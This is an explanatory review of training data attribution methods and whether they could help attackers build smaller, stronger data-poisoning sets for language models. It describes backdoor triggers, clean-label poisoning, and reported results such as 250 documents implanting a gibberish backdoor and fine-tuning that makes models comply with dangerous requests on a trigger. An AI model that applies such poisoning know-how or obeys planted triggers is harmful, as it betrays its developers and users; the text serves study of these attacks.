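# Training data attribution and data poisoning: can tools that trace model behaviour to data make poison sets smaller and stronger?

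## What are data poisoning and training data attribution?

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given model behaviour. Poisoning is a topic in computer security, while attribution was developed to explain and debug models. Both concern how individual examples affect a model's behaviour. An attacker who knew which examples had the largest effect might, in principle, need only ten to achieve what would otherwise take a hundred.

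Suppose a garden centre wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about plants, so it trains an existing language model further on 10,000 questions paired with good answers. A prankster wants the assistant to promote sunflowers.

### How an example changes a model

A neural network turns an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers set these values. In pretraining, a developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning, the only stage the garden centre does, continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset to improve the model in one domain.

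The arithmetic is much the same in both stages. For each example the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the desired answer a low probability. It then computes the gradient, the direction and size of the parameter change that would most quickly raise that loss, and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \, \ell(x, y; \theta_{\text{old}})$$

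Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\ell$ for the loss on question $x$ with answer $y$, and $\eta$ for the step size. In practice the program usually averages the gradients of a batch of examples before each step. The rule doesn't check where an example came from, so a pair the prankster wrote changes the parameters just as a pair from the head gardener does. Some pairs move the parameters much further than others in the direction the prankster wants.

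### How outside data gets in

Few organisations write all their own fine-tuning data. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) lists public instruction sets (collections of sample requests and responses), crowd workers and user interactions as common third-party sources. Quality control on this data can be weak. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes developers scraping data from the web and having non-experts label it, with no budget for checking.

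User logs are another source of training data. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company may train on new or resumed chats and coding sessions of consumer users who allow it. The change does not cover business customers or API use. Customers also upload data to fine-tune models. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* calls for example prompts with the desired outputs and suggests using historical or logged data. An upload can therefore contain poison either because the customer is an attacker or because the customer's logs include poisoned text that someone else wrote, which the customer may not notice.

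These datasets can have as few as ten examples, the minimum OpenAI accepts. OpenAI recommends starting with fifty, and one bad pair in a set of fifty is two per cent of the data.

### What an attacker may want

Security researchers first divide attacks by goal. An availability attack makes the model worse at everything. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe an early attack on spam filters in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The attackers planted spam full of words from ordinary mail, and after training on it, the filter began to reject legitimate messages. The garden prankster could do something similar by adding many nonsense answers to the dataset. Such damage is usually easy to notice because the model's ordinary test scores fall.

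Attacks with the other goals, called integrity attacks, leave general performance mostly intact. In a targeted attack, the prankster wants the model to make an error on a few chosen inputs, such as one particular question about overwintering lemon trees. If the prankster controls both the questions and the answers, they can do this simply by inserting several copies of that question with the wrong answer.

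A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the assistant recommends sunflowers whenever a customer mentions a balcony and gives sound advice otherwise. The garden centre could test it on hundreds of questions about lawns and roses and find nothing wrong. Authors disagree on whether backdoors are a kind of targeted poisoning. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats them as a special case of it, whereas Vassilev and colleagues treat them separately because the attacker has to control both the training data and something in the input at the time of use. With a language model, the attacker may need very little control over the input, since customers will mention balconies without the prankster's help.

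An attack with any of these goals can be clean-label, meaning that every poisoned example carries a label, or here an answer, that a human checker would accept. The prankster might add only questions about sunny balconies, each with an honest answer that reasonably suggests sunflowers. The model may learn from these pairs together to suggest sunflowers even for balconies that get no sun. *SAGE* (2026) points out that clean-label poison survives an inspection that would expose an altered label at once. But Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work, which is one reason a tool for finding the strongest harmless-looking examples would interest an attacker.

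### A taxonomy for language models

There is no standard way to classify these attacks. *SAGE* uses two axes, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses four, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) uses seven. For language models, the most useful scheme is probably the one in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), which selected 65 papers and recorded 34 traits of each. The review found that papers used terms inconsistently. Some used "stealthiness" to mean that the poison was hard to detect, and others to mean that only a small share of the data was poisoned. "Poisoning" itself covered two different acts, which the review separates. In data poisoning, the kind attribution is relevant to, the victim uses their own procedure to train on tampered data, while in model poisoning the attacker controls the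 training and hands over a finished model.

Fendley and colleagues describe an attack by four choices. The attacker picks a poison set, decides on a trigger function that modifies those examples, specifies the poison behaviour, and settles the deployment, which covers the split between data and model poisoning and whether inputs need any modification at the time of use. (Their "poison set" includes test inputs. Muhamed and colleagues mean only the examples that the attacker adds to the training data, which is the sense one needs for counting a budget.)

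The first three choices can each be "concrete" or "meta". A concrete choice is defined by strings of text, such as every question that contains the word "balcony". A meta choice is defined by a concept, such as every question about growing plants in very little space, however the customer words it. Language models can learn both kinds, but a defender who searches the data for odd words will find only the concrete kind.

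To measure an attack, the review uses six metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | The share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted |
| Clean performance | How well the poisoned model handles ordinary inputs |
| Efficiency | How attack success and clean performance change with the share of data that the attacker poisons |
| Persistence | The attack success that remains after further fine-tuning, a defence or a change of task |
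| Clean label | Whether a human would give the poisoned examples the same labels |
| Stealthiness | How well the poisoned data, or the poisoned model, escapes detection |

There are seven measures if the stealthiness of data and the stealthiness of models are counted separately. Attackers can measure success by degree, scoring each output from 0 to 1 and averaging the scores, which suits behaviours such as a slant in tone. Fendley and colleagues also object to calling an attack simply clean-label or not, and propose comparing the poisoned labels with human ones example by example. Hardly anyone does this, because it requires people to relabel the data.

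The review groups the papers under concepts, persistence, stealthiness and unusual tasks, and many papers belong to more than one group. Efficiency, which it places under stealthiness, appears in 28 of the 65 papers, and clean labels appear in only 15.

### Attribution as a question about absence

Attribution starts from a behaviour and looks for the data behind it. Suppose the garden centre notices the sunflower habit and suspects pair number 4,217. The direct test would be to delete that pair, train again from the same starting point, and see whether the assistant has become less inclined to recommend sunflowers. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats this comparison as the natural ground truth for any set $S$ of training examples. With the sign chosen so that a positive score means support for the behaviour, it reads

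$$I(S; x) = \ell(x; \theta^{\setminus S}) - \ell(x; \theta)$$

where $x$ is now a balcony question together with the sunflower answer, $\theta$ the parameters after normal training, and $\theta^{\setminus S}$ the parameters after training without $S$. If the loss on the sunflower answer goes up once $S$ has gone, then $S$ had been supporting that answer.

Nobody can run this test at scale, because checking each of 10,000 pairs takes 10,000 training runs, and there are more than $10^{33}$ ways to pick a group of ten. *MAGIC* (2025) also stresses that large-scale training is partly random, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different models, and that variation can hide the effect of removing one pair. Practical tools therefore estimate the effect without retraining for every example. The best-known tools use influence functions, which are formulas for how a trained model would change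 if one example counted slightly more or less.

A poison set is a group of examples, so its effect has to be considered as a whole. *GUDA* (2026) frames attribution in terms of how the model would behave if the whole group had been absent. The effect of removing a group can differ a good deal from the sum of its members' individual scores. If the prankster planted two nearly identical pairs, removing either one changes little because the other still teaches the sunflower habit, but removing both may end it. Many tools nonetheless score examples one by one and select the highest-scoring ones, which is exact only when the separate effects add up.

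An investigator wants to know how removing a training example would change the model. The question applies equally to adding one, and Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) frames it that way: how would the model's parameters, and therefore its outputs, change if a copy of a given example were added to the dataset? A poisoner wants to know nearly the same thing about a candidate example before planting it.

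### Potency, measured two ways

The poison budget is the number of examples, or the share of the data, that the attacker may add or alter. Potency is how successful the attack is with a poison set of a given size. Potency can be measured in two ways.

One way to measure the benefit of careful selection is to compare success rates at a fixed budget. For example, ten pairs picked at random from the prankster's stock might lead the assistant to recommend sunflowers on 20 of 100 balcony questions, while ten carefully chosen pairs raise that to 60. Another way is to compare the budgets needed to reach the same success rate. If random picking needs forty pairs to reach 60, careful selection has cut the budget to a quarter. The first measure suits an attacker with a limited number of slots, such as a crowd worker with one account. The second is more useful to a defender who hopes that small numbers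 of bad examples are harmless.

Both measures can be read from the same graph of success against budget. One is the success rate at a given budget and the other is the budget needed for a given success rate, but they can give different impressions. Fendley and colleagues observe that success often levels off as the share of poison grows. Where the curve is flat, a better method may save many examples yet barely raise the success rate, while where it is steep, one extra example can raise the rate a great deal. Muhamed and colleagues therefore ran their main comparisons at the smallest budget they had tested that gave any real success, where the choice of examples could still make a difference. Both measures depend on the model, the clean data around the poison and the training procedure as well as on the poison set.

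The question is whether an attacker who uses attribution to choose or craft poisoned examples gets a higher success rate than one who picks the same number at random, or the same success rate with fewer examples. Muhamed and colleagues kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and measured success rates from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples were in the set. This range shows that strong sets exist and that there is room to improve on random selection, but not whether attribution scores can find those sets.

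### What the attacker can see

An attacker's options depend largely on access to the target, the model that the victim will train. With full access, called white-box in the security literature, the attacker can read the target's parameters and compute gradients on it. Vassilev and colleagues also include knowledge of the training data in their definition, and they justify studying such strong attackers mainly as a worst-case test. Most attribution methods need white-box access because they use gradients or internal activations.

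An attacker without it can use a proxy model, a stand-in for the target that the attacker can inspect. The attacker computes scores on the proxy, uses them to pick the poison, and hopes the poison also works on the target. Proxies vary widely in how well they substitute for the target. If the garden centre has fine-tuned a model that anyone can download, the prankster can start from the same parameters and only has to guess the clean data and the training settings. Fendley and colleagues remark that many data poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which is easy to overlook when reading the papers' success rates.

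Query-only access means being able to train and test a model through a service without seeing its parameters or gradients. Unlike someone who can only chat with a finished model, the attacker can submit a dataset, wait for the fine-tuned model and measure what it does. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the company is winding down and has closed to new users, returns a usable model, some intermediate versions of it and summary figures such as the loss on held-out data. Muhamed and colleagues worked under similar limits when they fine-tuned Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through another company's API. Because the attacker cannot run gradient-based attribution on the target model, they have to use scores from a proxy model or learn by trial and error, which takes a complete fine-tuning run for every poison set tested.

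## How do attribution tools score and rank training examples?

An attribution tool takes a trained model, its training examples and a behaviour, and scores each example. Sorting the examples by score gives a ranking. Researchers usually represent the behaviour with a query, which is an input paired with an output, such as a balcony question with the sunflower answer. Tools differ in what the score estimates, how much access to the model the user needs, and how much computation they require.

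### Retraining, and an example with four numbers

The benchmark for most tools is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting an example and training the model again. This needs no gradients, only the ability to train the model and measure its output. Gradient-based tools try to predict the result of retraining from an already trained model.

We can work through such a prediction by hand, and see where it goes wrong, using a model with one parameter, $\theta$, that learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6. Its loss on a number $z$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. Training on all four numbers gives $\theta = 3$, and training without the 6 gives $\theta = 2$, so the true effect of removing the 6 is to change $\theta$ by −1.

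Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate this effect by treating removal as a change of weight. Each of $n$ examples has weight $1/n$ in the average loss, and removing an example changes its weight by $-1/n$. They calculate how fast the best parameters begin to move as the weight changes, and assume that the parameters keep moving at that rate:

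$$\theta_{\text{without } z} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z; \theta)$$

$H$ is the curvature of the average loss (its second derivative), which is 1 here. The gradient on the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the estimate is −3 divided by 4, or −0.75. The true change is −3 divided by the three remaining numbers, or −1. The estimate is too small because it doesn't account for each remaining number having more weight once the 6 is removed. With 10,000 numbers the error would be negligible, since dividing by 10,000 is almost the same as dividing by 9,999.

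Removing 3 instead changes nothing, because the mean of 1, 2 and 6 is still 3. The estimated change is also zero. But removing 3 and 6 together lowers the mean to 1.5, a change of −1.5, while the separate true effects add up to −1 and the estimates to −0.75. This happens because the 3 does affect the mean once the 6 is gone, raising it from 1.5 to 2. Assuming that effects add up, which is called additivity, therefore causes errors even if every individual score is exact.

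### Influence functions

To get from a change in parameters to a change in behaviour, Koh and Liang multiply by the gradient of the query's loss. For a query $q$ and a training example $z$, the influence score is

$$\text{score}(z, q) = \nabla_\theta \ell(q; \theta)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(z; \theta)$$

As in the deletion test, a positive score means that $z$ supports the behaviour. (Koh and Liang use the opposite sign because they describe adding weight to $z$. The factor $1/n$ is the same for every example and doesn't affect the ranking.)

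The rightmost term is the gradient of the example, which describes how training on the example pushes the parameters. The leftmost is the gradient of the behaviour, which describes how the query's loss changes as the parameters move. Between them is the inverse curvature. In a model with many parameters, the curvature $H$ is a matrix that measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the parameters move in each direction. An example can move the model a long way if it pushes the parameters in a direction that barely affects the loss on the other examples.

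Koh and Liang used a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s to show why the middle term, the curvature, matters. Without it, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a certain test image of a 7. Many of those images actually made the test image harder to recognise, because the model treated them as very different from it.

The method needs the trained parameters, the training data and the ability to compute gradients, which amounts to white-box access. The curvature takes the most computation. A model with a billion parameters has a curvature matrix with $10^{18}$ entries, which is too large to store or invert. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix. For each query, they approximate the product of the inverse curvature and the query's gradient, then compare that vector with the gradient of each training example. On a ten-digit version of the handwriting task,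 again with a simple model, the predicted effects of removing the 500 most influential images closely matched the effects of actual retraining.

### How researchers check the scores

Random variation between training runs can hide the effect of a single example, so researchers prefer to check attribution scores on groups of examples. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) drew 100 random subsets of the training data and predicted their ranking by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in each. They then trained models on every subset, repeating each training between 5 and 100 times to average out chance, and measured the actual ranking. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual rankings. A score of 1 means the tool ranked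 the subsets perfectly, and 0 means its predictions were unrelated to the outcome.

In a second test, the researcher removes the top-ranked examples supporting a correct prediction, retrains the model, and checks whether it now gets that prediction wrong. A poisoner picks from the top of the ranking, so this test is more relevant to them than the average accuracy of the scores. The random subsets used to compute LDS also contain few of the near-duplicates and other related examples that a ranking tends to put together, so a good LDS is weak evidence that the scores of a selected group will add up to the group's actual effect.

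Repeatedly retraining a model with billions of parameters takes too much compute. For models of that size, *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) instead used the tail-patch score, which measures how much the probability of the query's output rises after one further training step on the top-ranked examples. On a small model, where both tests were feasible, methods with a higher LDS also tended to have a higher tail-patch score. But the effect of one extra step at the end of training is weak evidence of what the same examples would do over a whole run.

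### Why the scores weaken in deep networks

The influence formula assumes that the training loss has a single best solution and that training has reached it. Neural networks break both assumptions. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the resulting mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts.

The first part comes from the starting point. A network has many good solutions, and retraining from scratch may reach a different one, but the formula covers only the solution near the current parameters. The second comes from damping, a constant that practitioners add to the curvature so that they can invert it. Damping in effect keeps the parameters close to their current values. The third comes from early stopping. If training ended before the loss reached its minimum, a retrained model may differ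 just because it trained for longer. The fourth comes from the straight-line assumption, which caused the error in the four-number example, and the fifth comes from computing the inverse only approximately.

Bae and colleagues measured each part of the mismatch on tasks from regression to language modelling. For each task, they deleted one random training example at a time, 20 times. The starting point, damping and early stopping accounted for most of the mismatch on every task. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation between influence scores and the effects of retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12 for each of five networks, which is close to no relation.

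The same scores agreed well with a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), with rank correlations from 0.52 to 0.99 across the same five networks. The PBRF describes how the trained model would change if one raised its loss on the example in question while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to what they were. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks accurately measure something different from what people thought they measured.

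Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled examples and even for designing poison. The second use seems more doubtful, because a poisoner needs to know what the victim's own training run will do with the planted examples, and a local adjustment to a finished model may be a poor guide to that. Still, the near-zero correlations probably make the scores look worse than they are, since those correlations come from a few single deletions, where real effects are tiny. The same study found that removing more examples makes the straight-line error grow sharply, so large groups are difficult for a different reason.

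Later work has mostly accepted the new target and improved the calculation. *Steering by Influence* (2026) sets out the standard version, which replaces the true curvature with the better-behaved damped Gauss–Newton matrix and treats the result as the exact influence on the PBRF. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

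### Comparing gradients directly

A simpler approach drops the curvature and follows the training steps. Suppose the program takes one step on example $z$ with step size $\eta_t$. The parameters move against the gradient of $z$, so to a first approximation the loss on the query changes by

$$\ell(q; \theta_{t+1}) - \ell(q; \theta_t) \approx -\eta_t \, \nabla_\theta \ell(q; \theta_t)^{\top} \nabla_\theta \ell(z; \theta_t)$$

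The step lowers the loss on the query if the two gradients point the same way, and leaves it unchanged if they are at right angles. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up these changes in loss over the steps that used $z$.

Following every training step takes a lot of computation, so in practice TracIn uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that the step-by-step version almost always gives two identical examples different scores because training reached them at different times, while the checkpoint version gives them the same score. Many users reduce the computation further by using only the final checkpoint, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024). That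 paper also notes that a few odd examples often have very large gradients and therefore score highly for almost any query. Dividing each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts, reduces this problem.

TracIn requires gradients and usually the checkpoints, but no curvature matrix or retraining. Its score does not include how later examples may reinforce or undo each training step's effect.

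*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea before the main training run to choose the training data. The user supplies a few examples of a desired skill, and the method searches a large pool for training examples whose gradients point the same way. Xia and colleagues had to change the method in several ways to make it work for language models. Developers usually fine-tune with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step using the history of earlier gradients, so LESS compares the gradient from the user's examples with the step Adam would take on each training example. Short answers have larger average gradients than long ones and would otherwise rank too high, so LESS compares only direction, not size.

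The scores also depend on checkpoints, which in turn depend on the data the user selects. LESS avoids this circularity by taking its checkpoints from a short warm-up run on a random 5% of the pool. To save memory, it trains only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA, and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

Xia and colleagues selected the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples for each of three benchmarks. Training on that 5% often gave better results than training on the whole pool. Examples that a smaller model had ranked highly also improved larger models and models of other families, which matters for anyone who has to work with a proxy model. But the experiment concerned useful skills and the selected sets contained thousands of examples, so it doesn't show that a ranking of ten poisoned examples would carry over.

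### Compressing the gradients

A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters, storing the gradients of a million examples would mean storing a quadrillion numbers. Several methods keep the influence formula but compress the quantities used in it.

*TRAK* (2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. This roughly preserves how similar the gradients are, and the scores depend only on that similarity. The method treats the network as if it responded linearly to changes in its parameters, so its accuracy depends on how well that approximation holds. TRAK also averages over several trained models or checkpoints, and *MAGIC* notes that each additional one requires another full set of gradients.

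EK-FAC compresses the curvature instead. It approximates each layer's curvature matrix by combining much smaller matrices that are easy to invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used it to apply influence functions to large language models. The gradients keep their full size, so they are too large to store, and the program has to recompute them for each new batch of queries.

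LoRIF compresses both the gradients and the curvature. It builds on LoGRA, an earlier method that applies random projection to each layer separately. The gradient of a layer is a table of numbers, and LoRIF approximates it by multiplying a single column by a single row, or a few of each. With one column and one row, a 100 by 100 table takes 200 numbers instead of 10,000. For the curvature, LoRIF keeps only the directions in which the training gradients vary most. The column-and-row approximation captures only 30 to 40% of the gradient (measured by its squared size) in two of the models that Li and colleagues examined. But the space it saves allows much less aggressive random projection, which improves accuracy more than the approximation reduces it.

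Li and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 233,000 passages of text:

| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, largest setting | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, smallest setting | 0.14 | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 seconds |
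| Compressed gradients without curvature | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of internal activations | 0.01 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

Leaving out curvature, with the same compressed gradients, lowers the LDS from 0.31 to 0.06. That comparison is somewhat unfair to methods such as LESS, which correct for gradient length and use several checkpoints. The drop was smaller on OLMo-3-7B, where the tail-patch score fell from 0.55% to 0.41%. Even the best method in the table falls far short of reproducing the ranking that retraining gives.

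The largest test used Apertus-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, and its 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. LoRIF needed about 200 hours of preparation on two GPUs, then processed 1,000 queries in 14 minutes. Its tail-patch score was 0.39%, against 0.18% for LoGRA. Most of the preparation time is spent computing a gradient for every example, so a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples takes far less time. As with other influence functions, the user needs the model's parameters and the training data.

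### Datamodels

It is also possible to learn the effect of data from experience. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe the approach, called datamodelling, as fitting a second model that predicts how the first will behave from the list of examples in its training set. The researcher trains many models on different random subsets and records each model's output on the query. In the simplest case the second model is linear:

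$$\text{output after training on } S \approx b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of example $i$. A Shapley value, a related score from game theory, is the average effect of adding an example to many subsets of the training data.

There are six ways to choose two of the four numbers, and the mean of each pair is half its sum, so a linear datamodel with weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 fits all six cases perfectly. But these weights describe models trained on half the data. The number 3 has a weight of 1.5, even though removing it from the full set doesn't change the mean. A datamodel's scores are reliable for training sets like those it was fitted to, but may be misleading for others.

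The method needs no gradients or parameters, so in principle it works with query-only access, but it requires many training runs. Kowal and colleagues describe leave-one-out and Shapley methods as prohibitively expensive even for small models, and a datamodel of a large model would also need far more runs than most people can afford.

### Probes and activation differences

The methods described so far measure a behaviour through particular queries, so their rankings can reflect a query's topic instead of the behaviour. If the query is a question about a balcony in Lisbon, the top-ranked examples may be about Lisbon. Kowal and colleagues replace the query's output with a concept. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and researchers can often find a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or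 malice. Such a direction is one kind of probe.

Let $a(x)$ be the activations at some layer for input $x$, and $v$ the direction for the concept. The amount of the concept present is $v^{\top} a(x)$. Concept Influence puts the gradient of that amount into the influence formula in place of the gradient of the query's loss:

$$\text{score}_v(z) = \nabla_\theta \left[ v^{\top} a(x) \right]^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \ell(z; \theta)$$

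This costs as much as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues then simplify it step by step until only a probe reading remains.

They first drop the curvature by setting $H$ to the identity matrix, as TracIn does. Next they use the chain rule. Both gradients describe effects that pass through the activations at the chosen layer, so the score becomes

$$v^{\top} M \, \nabla_a \ell(z)$$

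where $\nabla_a \ell(z)$ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the activations, and $M$ describes how far a parameter change that alters the activations on $z$ also alters them on $x$. Setting $M$ to the identity as well leaves $v^{\top} \nabla_a \ell(z)$, which measures whether training on the example would push the activations along the concept's direction.

Computing that gradient still takes effort, so they approximate it, apart from sign and scale, by a difference. They take the activations on the training answer and subtract the activations on the answer that the model itself would give to the same question:

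$$v^{\top} \left[ a(\text{training answer}) - a(\text{model's own answer}) \right]$$

This is the projection difference, which other researchers had already proposed on the intuition that training on an answer much more malicious than the model's own should make the model more malicious. The vector filter, $v^{\top} a(\text{training answer})$, leaves out the model's own answer. It is the fastest score to compute because it doesn't require generating answers, but it no longer measures whether an example would teach the model anything new.

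In this sense, probe scores are first-order approximations of influence on a concept. They keep the direct effect of an example and discard the second-order information about how the rest of the data would counteract it. The derivation makes the assumptions explicit but does not show that they hold. The strongest assumption is setting $M$ to the identity, which Kowal and colleagues justify by efficiency, without bounding the error. *Steering by Influence* also gives a reason to keep the curvature correction, which favours examples that affect the specific concept over examples that disturb the model in general.

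Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions and 1,170 with Concept Influence, not counting the time to prepare the curvature. The projection difference took 142 seconds, about 8 times faster, and the vector filter took 57 seconds, about 20 times faster. These two probe scores require access to activations and a suitable direction, but the user can compute both on the base model before any fine-tuning.

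When Kowal and colleagues used the scores to filter fine-tuning data, the faster versions worked well if the data resembled the situations in which the trait later appeared, but were much less reliable otherwise. On a set of maths problems with wrong solutions, the vector filter sometimes completely failed to identify the examples that made the model malicious, presumably because a wrong solution does not look malicious. Scores based on the concept direction agreed more with one another than the probe scores did with influence functions, so a probe is not simply a faster way to get the influence-function ranking.

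### Metagradients

TracIn does not account for what happens after each step, and influence functions use only the finished model. The alternative is to differentiate through the training run itself. Each step's result feeds into the next, so one can work backwards from the final loss on the query to find how it would have changed if example $i$ had counted slightly more at each step where it appeared. The result is the metagradient with respect to that example's weight. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), this approach does not require training to have converged. It also works for models trained in several stages, which influence functions cannot distinguish.

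Memory is the obstacle to working backwards, which requires the model's state at every step. In 2024, Bae and colleagues proposed a compromise called SOURCE. It divides the training run into segments, assumes that gradients and curvature stay roughly stable within each, and needs only about six checkpoints. It predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged.

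*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that computes the derivative exactly. The obvious method, recording every operation, would take terabytes even for a small digit classifier. REPLAY instead saves only a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training. This works if the program fixes every random choice, so that a rerun gives identical results. REPLAY splits the run into $k$ segments, each of those into $k$ more, and so on. For a run of 1,000 steps split ten ways, it stores roughly 30 states and does about four times the computation of ordinary training.

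In standard training routines, a tiny change in the data can have erratic effects on the final model, so even exact metagradients are often infinite or useless. Engstrom and colleagues had to adjust the routines until the outcome changed smoothly with the data. *MAGIC*, which uses REPLAY for attribution, reports that a few hundred preliminary training steps are often enough to get this smoothness. Fine-tuning is probably one of the easier cases, because it starts from a model that is already trained.

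The accuracy is far beyond that of the other methods. After removing a random 1% of the data for an image classifier, *MAGIC* predicted the order of the resulting losses with an LDS of 0.96, against 0.25 for the better of TRAK and EK-FAC. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, it reached 0.97, while the other two did no better than guessing. (These figures are not comparable with those in the table above, which come from removing half of the data and averaging over several training runs.)

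Even an exact derivative gives only a linear estimate of the effect of removing data. For the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6, a metagradient would also predict a change of −0.75 from removing 6, while the actual change is −1. The estimate can become less accurate as more data is removed. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) found that the LDS on the image classifier fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the data instead of 1%. For a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories, it stayed above 0.99 in both cases.

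Answering one query by backpropagating through the whole training run takes three to five times as long as training the model once. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single query on the image classifier, but they can answer many queries with little extra compute, whereas backpropagation needs another pass through the run for each one. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the number of passes. One pass can measure a weighted mixture of queries as easily as a single query, so they reconstructed the scores for 500 queries from 50 well-chosen mixtures. This took a tenth of the work, but the LDS dropped to 0.34 on the image classifier and 0.39 on the language model, well under half its value when each query has its own pass. With 100 mixtures, it was 0.45 and 0.55.

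The near-perfect results also depend on knowing the training run completely. *MAGIC* predicts how changing the data would change one particular model, given the same starting parameters and order of examples. A developer can record these, but an outsider who plants data usually cannot know how the victim will shuffle it. Averaging the predictions over many random orders would estimate the typical effect, but it would mean repeating the whole calculation for each order, and chance differences between runs would remain. Someone who controls a training run can use the same derivatives to change data as well as score it, as Engstrom and colleagues did to design poison for an image classifier.

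## How much poison is enough when nobody optimises it?

Attackers can write poison by hand, or have a language model write it, and plant it without scoring any examples. Attribution helps them only if it works better than this crude approach.

### A few hundred documents

Researchers used to state the poison budget for pretraining as a percentage of the data. This made large models look fairly safe, because developers train them on more text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 0.1% of the data might be 260 million tokens (words and word fragments), far more than most attackers could plant.

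*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Three runs of each combination gave 72 models.

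The poison taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

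Only three document counts were tested, so the number required could still rise somewhat between 100 and 250 as models grow. But the backdoor appeared at similar stages of training in models of different sizes, so any rise is probably small. One plausible reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data.

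Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They continued the pretraining of a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, with poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, but the attack took more examples when many of them fell into the same batch. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poison, and that crowding the examples together leaves fewer such steps.

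Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, chosen partly because researchers can measure them without fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues say more complex behaviours might need more data. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

### Crude poison in fine-tuning

The same study also tested fine-tuning, with a more harmful goal. Souly and colleagues used poisoned examples to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a downloadable model from Meta, to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The attack success rate again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and changed little as the clean data varied from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still behaved normally without the trigger. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning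 service, so the attack worked without access to the model's parameters or gradients, and without a proxy model.

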